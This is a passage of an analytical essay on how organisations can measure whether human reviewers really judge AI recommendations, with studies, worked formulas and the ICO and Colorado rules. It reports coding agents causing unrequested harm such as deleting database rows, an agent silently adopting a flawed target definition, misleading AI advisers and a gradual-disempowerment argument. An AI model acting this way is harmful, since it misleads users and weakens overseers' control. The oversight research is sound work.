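The hypothesis is therefore too broad. An operator's presence or signature seems to offer a company little protection against claims for damages. It may do more to protect the company's reputation or keep its managers out of criminal court, as in Tempe, where Uber paid the victim's family and Vasquez was convicted. The French judgment shows that even this protection can fail, and in the Robodebt affair investigators found misconduct by senior officials. A few prominent cases can't establish how often either outcome occurs.

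### Workers whose warnings go unheeded

Medsker and Virmani also object that Elish's concept draws attention to the accident and away from the work that prevents accidents. Many supposedly autonomous systems depend on people such as data annotators, content moderators and junior operators, who correct the systems' mistakes every day. When these workers report an error, the company may treat the report as more training data when it should treat it as a professional judgement. The system then gets the credit for the reliability the workers provide.

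On this view, the harm begins long before anything fails. Medsker and Virmani draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, the wrong of denying people credibility because of their social position. They add moral injury, the harm of having to witness or take part in wrongs one can't prevent. An officer who repeatedly reports that the software misreads payroll data, but must keep signing its letters, could suffer both without ever being blamed.

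The criticism is partly fair. Elish's definition covers only what happens when a system malfunctions. But she mentions that the management climate at Three Mile Island may have discouraged operators with safety concerns from acting, and she lists new forms of harm to workers among the stakes. Medsker and Virmani's article is an essay and doesn't measure how often companies discount such warnings.

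Ignored warnings also affect who deserves the blame later. Suppose the officer reported the payroll error in March, her manager did nothing, and she signed a wrong refusal in June. A log of sign-offs would contain only the June entry. Anyone who used it to assign responsibility would start with the officer, even though she was the only one who had tried to fix the problem.

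## Whether deferring to the machine gives better results

An officer who keeps signing letters she has tried to correct has lost control of the decisions, but claimants may still be better off. If the software is wrong on 5% of claims and officers working alone are wrong on 10%, then letting the software decide 10,000 claims means 500 fewer people get a wrong decision. On this view, a falling human share of decisions is often an improvement, and an organisation that resists it protects its staff's role while the public gets worse decisions. The argument is strong where the software decides better than people do and people make its decisions worse when they step in. Whether both conditions hold is a factual question, and the answer varies from task to task.

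### How good a reviewer has to be

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting a machine's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. When a question has a right answer, it is easy to work out the standard a reviewer has to meet.

Suppose a claim can only be paid or refused, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always puts it right. Let *m* be the share of recommendations that are right, *k* the officer's catch rate, and *f* the share of right recommendations that she wrongly overrides. Then:

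**accuracy after review = *m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*k***

Her review helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds, which means ***k* / *f* must exceed *m* / (1 − *m*)**. The table applies this to an officer who catches 40% of wrong recommendations and overrides 4% of right ones, so *k* / *f* is 10.

| Software's accuracy alone | Ratio of *k* to *f* needed | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|
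| 85% | 5.7 | 87.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 93.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 95.4% |

The same officer improves the results of the weakest system and worsens those of the other two. But the table treats all mistakes as equally bad. If letting a wrong output through does five times as much harm as overriding a right one, the ratio she needs falls to a fifth of what it was, and her review is worthwhile again at 95%. This is often the case with a coding agent, because a needless refusal wastes a minute while a bad approval can delete a database.

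Older experiments fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was stronger and better when the person was. Those experiments predate today's agents, so the averages are now mostly of historical interest, but adding a weaker partner can still make a stronger one's results worse.

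Even skilled people can do worse with a machine's help. The Transmitter recounts a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that help which benefits the average reader also benefits the best ones.

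### Harm in sessions with and without manual approval

Anthropic compared outcomes in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

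Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. For flagged sessions in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most approval prompts, the rate was 2.4%. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The gap is in the same direction as in the company's test on dangerous commands, but its size means little because users weren't assigned to a mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work under manual approval, so serious accidents would be more common there even if the two methods were equally safe.

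The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would be harmful, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The comparison could equally be biased against auto mode, since it lets the agent work for longer and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

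The grading may also be unreliable. A developer who reads a prompt, understands that the command will delete data and approves it has arguably asked for the deletion, but a grader looking only at her original instruction could count it as unrequested. Anthropic reports no comparison of the model's grades with human ones. The evidence is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who says manual approval is safer as people actually practise it, but it doesn't show how much harm the automatic check prevents.

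### Fewer errors in one study, a hidden error in another

IT之家 reports that in the farming trial, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or coding, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analyses took a median of 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

If the comparison group was the 11 analysts who chose to work without the agent, 55% is six people, and 6% of the other 50 is three. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but much of it could come from differences between the two groups, because people who turn down an agent may differ in how they code, how hard they try or how familiar they are with the tools. With only 11 people, the true rate for analysts like them could also be anywhere from about a quarter to over four-fifths. It seems likely that the agent prevented errors, but a fair estimate of how many would require randomly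 assigning analysts to work with or without it.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a task where a coding agent was the source of the error. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The task came from a real hiring test. Its instructions said that the data didn't record who had left, and participants had to construct a substitute for that record.

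An analyst might decide, for example, that a sharp drop in meetings means someone has left. If she then lets the model use meetings to predict departures, it only recovers her own definition. Its measured accuracy will be 90% or more, but she will learn nothing about who leaves. The agent made this mistake by default when the researchers just gave it the instructions. Fifteen participants built a model. Eleven of the models had the flaw, and none of the people who built those 11 noticed it.

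Ma and colleagues also rated how much of the decision-making each person had kept. People who kept more tended to produce less complete work (a correlation of −0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1) but understand it much better afterwards (0.73). Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding, while one data scientist understood everything but finished an eighth of the task.

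According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants with a good understanding scored 62% for validity and the rest 51%, a difference that isn't statistically significant in so small a group. Nobody did the main task without the agent, so the study can't show that delegation made the work worse. In a follow-up exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis whose text misdescribed correlations of almost zero, and all of them missed that too.

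The two studies are consistent with each other. Ma and colleagues picked a task they knew the agent got wrong and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the farming analysts had the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick. Deferring to the agent helps when its default is sound and hurts otherwise, but the people in both studies were poorly placed to judge whether it was sound.

An organisation also can't find out by asking the people who use the machine. Among the 20 professionals, those who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result (0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the experiment with advisers that secretly promoted a worse option, about 98% of people called a neutral adviser helpful with financial decisions. The misleading advisers scored only 11 and 19 points lower, so a manager who saw only their ratings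 would probably be pleased.

### What happens to people's skill

Comparisons of this kind treat human ability as fixed. If people get worse at a task because the machine does it, a later comparison will favour the machine by a wider margin, and part of that margin will result from having deferred to it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each doctor had done more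 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and critics quickly proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have found adenomas less often because they were busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. And in the second period doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations even with the software, a lower rate than without it in the first period. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The study is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse, though it justifies a longer trial with a comparison group that never uses the software.

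In software work, the evidence is mostly self-reported. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a staff study that surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, describes a paradox of supervision in which overseeing AI takes technical skills that relying on it may erode. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer from the study who said that junior colleagues come with fewer questions, but acknowledged that AI can answer their questions faster and speed up technical learning.

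An organisation can also lose skills by no longer training new people, even if its current staff keep theirs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of agents has grown. Anthropic is one unusual company, and the two trends may have separate causes. But most senior reviewers were once juniors, and their expertise matters. Among the 20 professionals, experts scored 51% for understanding against 22% for novices, although three of the eight experts had delegated so much that they scored zero.

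Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again, but reviewers need much the same skill to catch the machine's mistakes. If the catch rate of the officer in the earlier table fell from 40% to 20%, her review would make even the weakest software's results slightly worse, taking them from 85% to 84.6%. Her manager could then correctly conclude that human review adds nothing, without asking whether it used to.

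### Why control can matter when accuracy rises

Even if an office measures all this properly and finds that deferring to the software gives better results, there are still reasons to care about the human share of decisions, some stronger than others.

First, a single system makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims come from seasonal workers. Officers wrongly decide 1,000 claims at random, including about 50 from seasonal workers. The software makes half as many errors, but they affect all 500 seasonal workers. An advice charity that saw officers pay 450 seasonal workers and refuse 50 could ask why, but 500 identical refusals by the software would look like policy.

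When analyses share one agent's defaults, their agreement can mislead in the same way, and Herdagdelen and colleagues include reviews of AI safety among the work at risk, according to IT之家. Having agents check each other may not help much. In the hiring task, one professional made agents criticise each other's work and another asked the agent to check its own, but neither professional learned of the flaw in the model.

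Human reviewers aren't automatically an independent check either. In Anthropic's test, testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. So people did worst where a second opinion was most needed, presumably because those commands looked harmless to everyone. Adding all the testers' refusals to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Officials can share prejudices too, as in the Dutch student grants department. People should therefore be kept involved to look at patterns or approach a file differently from the software, not to recheck the same information in the same way. The amount they can review is also limited. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce.

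A second reason is that someone has to answer to the people affected. The two designers who scored zero couldn't have explained their model to an employee whom it marked as likely to leave. One participant told Ma and colleagues that he wouldn't hand over a whole task in one go if he had to present the result to leadership and be responsible for it. An accurate office could meet part of this need without a person behind every decision, by publishing its rules, giving clear reasons and offering an appeal to someone who can change the outcome. It would still need people who understand how the decisions come about and have the power to alter them.

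Accuracy also can't be the standard when a question has no right answer. The farming analysts who used the agent made few serious errors but still let it settle most questions of method. Whether a subsidised service should count as a success because it raises yields or because it cuts costs depends on what the cooperative wants. A more capable agent can work out the consequences of each choice more reliably, but that doesn't give it a better claim to choose. The opening argument, that the software simply decides better, therefore doesn't apply to decisions like these.

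### Whether institutions need to depend on people

The most far-reaching reason comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and thought. A state funded by taxes on wages has to keep its workers reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whether or not its leaders care about them.

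On this argument, both kinds of influence weaken if AI replaces that work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and striking workers lose their leverage when a company can replace them overnight. Competition makes it hard for firms to resist this change, since a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that doesn't. Each loss of influence also worsens the other, because companies that gain economic power can use it to shape the laws and opinions that might have restrained them.

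Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps richer than before, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Neither requires an AI that seizes power or even one that makes bad decisions. Each replacement of a human by an AI could raise accuracy, so a record of outcomes would look good for most of the decline in human control. This makes the argument hard to answer with studies like those above.

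A fall in officers' influence at a benefits office is also no evidence that citizens across a whole civilisation are losing theirs. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. They describe a mechanism by which people could lose influence and give reasons to expect it, but they don't measure it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind, including theirs, take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. The objection is partly fair, because institutions would still need people if AI stopped short of replacing them in most roles. But the mechanism doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses, and a pause would delay it without removing the incentives behind it.

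A deeper difficulty is that dependence may explain less than the argument requires. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, whose labour they don't need. Norway draws a large income from oil and still serves its citizens well, although many other oil states don't. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have votes and working relatives, and that Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. With either reply, they would concede that law, elections and habit can protect people long after their work has stopped mattering, at least while other people run the institutions that enforce those protections. The department's own staff failed to stop Robodebt, which ended after pressure from government lawyers and a court case. The argument is strongest for a society that also automates those outside checks, one by one, each time because the machine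 was more accurate.

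## Measures that would reveal a falling human share

An organisation may have good reasons to let people make fewer decisions than before. But it can only choose this deliberately if it notices the change, and a count of approvals won't show it. Other measures would, though each takes resources and could be gamed by staff or managers. Suppose the benefits office handles 3,000 files a quarter and officers override 2% of recommendations. They spend five minutes on a file when they can see the recommendation and 15 minutes when they can't.

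### Hiding the recommendation

A blind first judgement measures how often officers disagree with the software. Each quarter the software picks 300 files at random and hides its recommendation until the officer has recorded a decision. If officers decide 30 of the 300 differently from the software, independent disagreement is 10%. The office then reveals the recommendation and lets the officers change their decisions. If they switch to the recommendation in 24 of the 30 cases, their deference rate is 80%.

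Thirty disagreements are too few for a precise figure, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Committing to an answer first may also change how officers respond to the recommendation, as it seems to have done in the heart-sound trial.

The office can avoid this second problem by using the blind files only to measure disagreement and taking the override rate from the other 2,700 files. By the earlier formula, a 2% override rate and a 10% disagreement rate again imply that officers defer 80% of the time. The range of uncertainty is somewhat narrower, about 69% to 87%, and the estimate now describes ordinary work. The estimate is too low if officers sometimes override recommendations they agree with.

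Each of the 300 blind files takes ten extra minutes, which adds 50 hours of work a quarter. Officers can spoil the test by typing a hasty first answer that they expect to revise, or by guessing the recommendation from something else on the screen, such as a queue that puts risky claims first. Managers can also spoil it by exempting difficult files.

The office can go further and never show officers a recommendation for some files, chosen at random. It can't ethically slant recommendations about claimants at random, as the farming trial did with its analysts. If officers pay 70% of claims without the software's advice and 62% with it, the advice changes at least eight outcomes in every hundred, and could change more because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The office would need about 547 files in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

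When officers decide files without seeing the software's recommendation, the office can also check whether they are losing skill, because their decisions would get less accurate each year. If the software is better than the officers, hiding its recommendation means more wrong decisions for claimants. To protect claimants, the office can record the officer's decision, compare it with the hidden recommendation and send any disagreement to a second officer before a letter goes out. It should also assign officers to these files at random, so that a manager can't make the results look better by giving the files to the best officers.

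### Planting known mistakes

Seeded errors measure the catch rate, and airports have used them for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn at once that the threat was artificial, whether they caught it or missed it. The airport can work out each screener's catch rate without anyone carrying a weapon through security.

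A benefits office could write fictional claims with wrong recommendations and mix them into the queue. The best test claims are based on real mistakes found on appeal, with the personal details changed. Officers should know that the queue contains test claims but not which ones. The system must not send a decision letter for a test claim, whatever the officer clicks.

The comparison with airports is imperfect because people can disagree about whether a refusal is wrong, while a gun in a bag is plainly a threat. The office should therefore plant only mistakes that several experts have independently recognised. It also can't plant mistakes it doesn't know about, so if the software has begun to misread a new kind of payslip and nobody has noticed, the test files won't include that error and a high catch rate will be falsely reassuring.

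An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation may be deferring to it, or may not know the right answer. The office can separate the two causes by giving the same files to other officers without a recommendation. If 85% of them decide correctly, compared with 60% of the officers who saw the wrong recommendation, the recommendation accounts for 25 percentage points of the second group's 40% error rate.

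Officers may learn to spot test files, for instance because the claimant has no earlier correspondence, and warn colleagues. A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious mistakes. It helps if a separate team writes the files, retires them once officers have seen them and keeps their difficulty constant. The office should also keep the number of test files constant, because laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Planting more errors could therefore raise the catch rate by itself.

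### Less able to judge, or readier to accept

The catch rate can fall because officers have become worse at recognising mistakes or less willing to act on their doubts. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour by the system and then deciding whether to override it. Psychologist Markus Langer, one of Gaube's co-authors, has with other colleagues applied signal detection theory to this problem. Researchers first developed the theory to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise.

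The theory assumes that each file makes the officer suspicious to some degree. Wrong recommendations produce more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. **Sensitivity**, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The **criterion**, written *c*, is the amount of suspicion the officer needs before she overrides a recommendation. It is zero when she sets it halfway between the two averages, and higher when she is more willing to accept recommendations.

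Calculating them takes two figures, the catch rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of right recommendations that she overrides. The function *z* converts each percentage into a position on the standard bell curve:

***d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)**

***c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]**

An officer who catches 80% of wrong recommendations and overrides 10% of right ones has *z* values of 0.84 and −1.28, so her sensitivity is 2.12 and her criterion is 0.22. The table compares these results with two possible later ones.

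| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Readier to accept | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| Less able to judge | 61% | 24% | 0.99 | 0.21 |

In the second row, she can tell good recommendations from bad almost as well as before, but she now needs much stronger evidence before she objects, so training her to spot mistakes would do little good. The office should look instead at what discourages her from objecting, such as the paperwork for an override or the number of files waiting. In the third row, she is as willing to object as before but has lost much of her ability to judge recommendations, so training or better information might help.

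The move towards acceptance isn't necessarily bad for claimants. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she starts by missing 10 of them and overriding 95 right ones. Later she misses 30 but overrides only about 10 right ones, so her total mistakes fall from 105 to about 40. This is worse only if missing a wrong recommendation does more than about four times as much harm as overriding a right one. An office that finds its criterion rising has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it can say whether anything has gone wrong.

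The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations, which is only roughly true of real people. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. If the officer overrides one of 100 right recommendations, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to over 5%. With that uncertainty alone, her sensitivity in the second row could be from about 1.3 to 3.2. The office therefore needs several hundred files with right recommendations as well as the planted mistakes.

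### How many planted mistakes are enough

An office that plants ten errors a quarter will learn very little, because its catch rate could easily move by 20 points through luck. For two periods with the same number of errors *n*, the usual approximation is:

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the catch rates before and after. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 79 seeded errors in each period. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the office would need 291 in each period.

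These numbers apply to the office as a whole. Testing each of 20 officers this precisely would take 1,580 seeded errors a period, more than half of the office's files. Even for the whole office, 79 seeded errors are slightly too few when each officer sees several, because an officer who misses one is more likely to miss the next. About 100 would be safer if officers differ moderately.

If the office plants more errors in the first period, it can plant fewer in later ones, because every later comparison uses the first period's figure. With 300 planted in the first period, it needs only about 53 in each later period to detect a fall from 80% to 60%.

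### Checking whether the overrides were right

Planted mistakes may differ from real ones, so the office should also check real decisions. A panel of two experts decides a sample of files again from the original documents, without knowing what the software recommended or the officer decided. The sample must include files on which the officer accepted the recommendation.

Suppose the panel checks all 60 of the quarter's overrides and agrees with the officer on 45, or 75%. It also checks 150 of the 2,940 accepted recommendations and finds that six were wrong, which suggests about 118 wrong acceptances in total. The software was therefore wrong on about 163 files, and officers caught only 45 of them, a catch rate of 28%, even though most of their overrides were correct. Because this estimate is based on just six wrong acceptances, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%,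 so a larger sample would be worthwhile.

An officer judged only on the accuracy of her overrides can score 100% by overriding only the most obvious errors. Counting the errors she accepts as well prevents this. Appeals cannot replace the panel, because people who appeal differ from those who don't.

Measurement on this scale takes a lot of time for a small office. Preparing and reviewing 79 seeded errors might take 46 hours, at 35 minutes each, and the panel would need 105 hours. With the blind first judgements, the total is about 200 hours a quarter, compared with the 250 hours that officers spend reviewing 3,000 files. An office with 30,000 files would need samples of about the same size, so the tests would take the equivalent of about 8% of its review time. A small office could run the tests once a year, or share test files and a panel with other offices.

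### What existing records can add

The office already records when officers open and close each file, so checking review times takes almost no extra work. Very short times rule out careful review, as they did at Cigna, but how the times vary between files matters more than the average. Officers who are using their judgement should spend longer on files that colleagues find difficult. Officers who spend the same 40 seconds on a simple claim and on one that blind reviewers disagree about probably aren't reading either claim.

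Equal time on every file isn't a good target. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning where the system was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. A manager who demanded a minimum time on every file would discourage those approaches and encourage officers to leave files open just to reach the minimum.

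Differences between officers' override rates are also informative if the office assigns files at random. If all officers had the same 2% override rate, most who reviewed 500 files would make between 4 and 16 overrides. An officer with 30 and another with none are applying different standards, so some claimants' results depend on who opened the file. This is unfair, but it shows that people affect outcomes. If the gap later closes because everyone makes almost no overrides, human influence has probably fallen, but it may not have if the gap closes because the office has issued clearer guidance. A closing gap is therefore only a reason to investigate. Officers can defeat this measure by agreeing on a safe number of overrides.

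Another measure is how well the machine's output alone predicts the final outcome. When the output is simply a recommendation to pay or refuse, this is the same as the approval rate. It becomes useful when the office compares it with decisions officers make without seeing the recommendation. If recommendations match 98% of ordinary outcomes but only 90% of these blind decisions, the advice accounts for the eight-point difference.

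The office can also check whether information the software doesn't use still affects decisions. Suppose officers read letters about hardship but the software doesn't. Among applicants with similar scores, officers at first refuse 90% of those without a letter and 60% of those with one. Three years later, the figures are 90% and 88%. The letters have almost stopped affecting decisions, so officers have probably stopped reading them or giving them weight. The check takes an analyst a day or two, and front-line staff can't easily manipulate the result. But the difference would also disappear if the software began to read the letters, so the office has to check its record of changes to the software.

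### A log of design changes

None of those measures would show who moved a cut-off. For that, the office needs a log of every change to thresholds, defaults, data, routing and software versions, with the people responsible and the number of cases affected. To find the number, it runs the old and new versions on the same past files and counts the differences. Three entries might look like this:

| Change | Who chose it | Who approved it | Recommendations changed, out of 10,000 |
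|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for refusal lowered from 70 to 60 | Head of fraud | Director, after seeing the count | 800 |
| Missing payroll months filled with an average | Coding agent, without instruction | Official who tested the program | 310 |
| "Approve" preselected on the screen | Software supplier | Nobody | 0 |

The second entry is the most worrying for human control, because no person chose the rule. It will sometimes be hard to tell whether a person or an agent made a choice, as it was in Anthropic's study of coding sessions.

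The preselected button in the third entry may change what officers do with the recommendations, even though it doesn't change the recommendations themselves. To measure that effect, the office would have to show the new screen to a random half of officers and compare their overrides with the other half's.

Running old files through two versions takes little work if the office has kept the old version. If a supplier replaces it without warning, the office can't make the comparison unless it has stored the old version's recommendations on a fixed set of files. Officials might also avoid scrutiny by dividing a large change into small ones. Ten changes that each affect 90 files out of 10,000 would each pass a limit of 100 but could together affect 900. The office should also compare each new version with the one it first deployed.

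A log of this kind is more useful if it records which version of the system produced each decision. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would require a notice to people who receive an unfavourable decision, giving the system's version number, if it has one, and describing the part that the system and any human reviewers played.

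### Fixing the baseline and keeping it comparable

The best time to measure all this is just before the system goes live. For a few weeks, officers decide claims as usual while the software makes recommendations that nobody sees. This gives the office a record of how people decided before the software could influence them, which it can't collect later. Once the system is in use, the office can check whether officers have adopted the software's way of weighing evidence by having new recruits, or officials elsewhere who have never used the system, decide a fixed set of old files. Blind first judgements alone won't reveal this change.

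An office that already uses a system has missed that chance. It can still set a baseline today, but should say that the figure may already reflect years of decline.

The mix of claims will change, and this can imitate or hide a fall. In the next table, officers catch fewer mistakes in both kinds of claim, but the office has also begun to receive more simple claims, where mistakes are easier to find:

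| | At deployment | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on simple claims | 90% | 80% |
| Catch rate on complex claims | 50% | 40% |
| Share of claims that are simple | 80% | 95% |
| Overall catch rate | 82% | 78% |
| Overall catch rate with the original mix of claims | 82% | 72% |

The headline figure falls by only four points, to 78%. Applying the later catch rates to the original mix of claims gives 72%, the full fall of ten points. The office should publish both figures, because the 78% describes the claims people make and the 72% shows how the reviewers have changed.

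A new version of the software may make fewer but subtler mistakes, so the old test files may no longer resemble what officers face. The office should run old and new test files side by side for at least one period and report both series. The old files show whether officers have changed, and the new ones show how well they cope with the current software. Replacing the original baseline with each upgrade would bring back the shifting-baseline problem. If the office starts handling a new kind of claim, that kind needs its own dated baseline.

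If the office decides that less human involvement is right, it can record that decision and who agreed to it, and set a new target. It should leave the original figure in place so that anyone can see how far the office has moved.

### Why an override quota repeats the mistake

Requiring a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping can increase errors. Suppose the software makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 files. An officer catches 12 of them and wrongly overrides 10 correct recommendations, so she makes 22 overrides and leaves 18 files with the wrong outcome. Her manager then requires overrides on 5% of files, or 50. She has already overridden everything that looked wrong to her, so she picks 28 more files almost at random. Nearly all of those recommendations were right, so the number of wrong outcomes rises to about 46.

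An override quota fails for the same reason as a count of approvals, because an officer can override or approve a decision without exercising judgement. The better measures are harder to fake, but they would also become less reliable if officers' pay or managers' promotion depended on them. It is safer to have a team outside the line of management run the tests, and to use the results to change workloads and screens rather than to rank individuals.

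### What the British regulator asks for

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, comes close to requiring some of this. In *Human review*, part of its audit expectations, the ICO tells organisations to document how human reviewers will test a system for statistical accuracy and bias, including the sampling method and size, the target accuracy rate and the acceptable tolerance. A benefits office could apply the same plan to its reviewers, for instance by setting a target catch rate of 80% and investigating whenever the rate falls below 70%.

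The legal test concerns the quality of a person's involvement. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that under the ICO's updated guidance, the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. An office can prove authority with a job description and understanding with a training record, but catch and deference rates would help show whether officers use that authority and understanding. The ICO put its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation in March. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, so there is still an opportunity to include such measures.

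In one of the ICO's examples, a hiring manager considers the promising candidates properly but clicks through the rejections of those the software has marked "red". The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. An average across all candidates would hide this. If the manager reads the files of all 200 promising candidates and none of the 100 marked red, she has still read two-thirds of the files. Organisations should therefore calculate deference and catch rates separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

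Older guidance from 2019 is easier to misuse. According to the ICO, it told reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than "routinely" apply it. Weighing it up is the right standard, but an organisation that wants to prove its reviewers don't routinely agree may just count overrides.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado instead puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Its law on automated decision-making takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to systems that "materially influence" important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and public benefits. The state's attorney general adopted rules for it on 19 November 2026. Rule 6.2, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes material influence if a system produces something like a score or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews it "before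 or during the decision-making process".

The presumption is about whether the law covers the system, not whether the decision was unfair. An organisation can rebut it with evidence that the person who made the decision independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rule's example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews the candidates and sees their AI scores. The law still presumes that the scores had an influence, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who hired the top name on the list without looking at anything else could not rebut the presumption.

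A presumption of influence fits the farming trial, in which few analysts mentioned the agent that had swayed them. But the evidence Colorado accepts to rebut that presumption is weaker than it looks, because a score can change the result even when a person carefully reviews other evidence. The heart-sound participants who judged first had examined the evidence themselves and were free to disagree, yet they still gave up many correct answers.

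An earlier version, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), dealt with this better and offered two possible wordings. Under the first, an organisation could rebut the presumption by showing that the person had recorded an independent judgement before the system's output was available. Such a blind first judgement is much stronger evidence of what the person would have decided alone. The second relied on independent review, authority and expertise, which is closer to the adopted evidence that Staney describes. Both also covered outputs that set a threshold or screen the information a decision-maker sees, so they included some upstream decisions that an approval log misses.

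According to Staney, the adopted rule also accepts evidence that the organisation made a decision inconsistent with the output. That is reasonable for a single candidate, but as a general sign of independence it would have the same fault as an override quota, because an employer could make a few contrary decisions just to have them on record.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, are less strict for employers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a system only if the business uses its output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet those conditions falls outside the rules, even if the reviewers almost always follow the machine.

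Business groups think Colorado has gone too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about an October draft, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption and complained that it had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. That complaint is fair, since good evidence of independent judgement takes staff time that small organisations may not have. This is also a reason to let them prove independence with a well-designed sample instead of paperwork for every decision.

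The rule's effect is uncertain for now. Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

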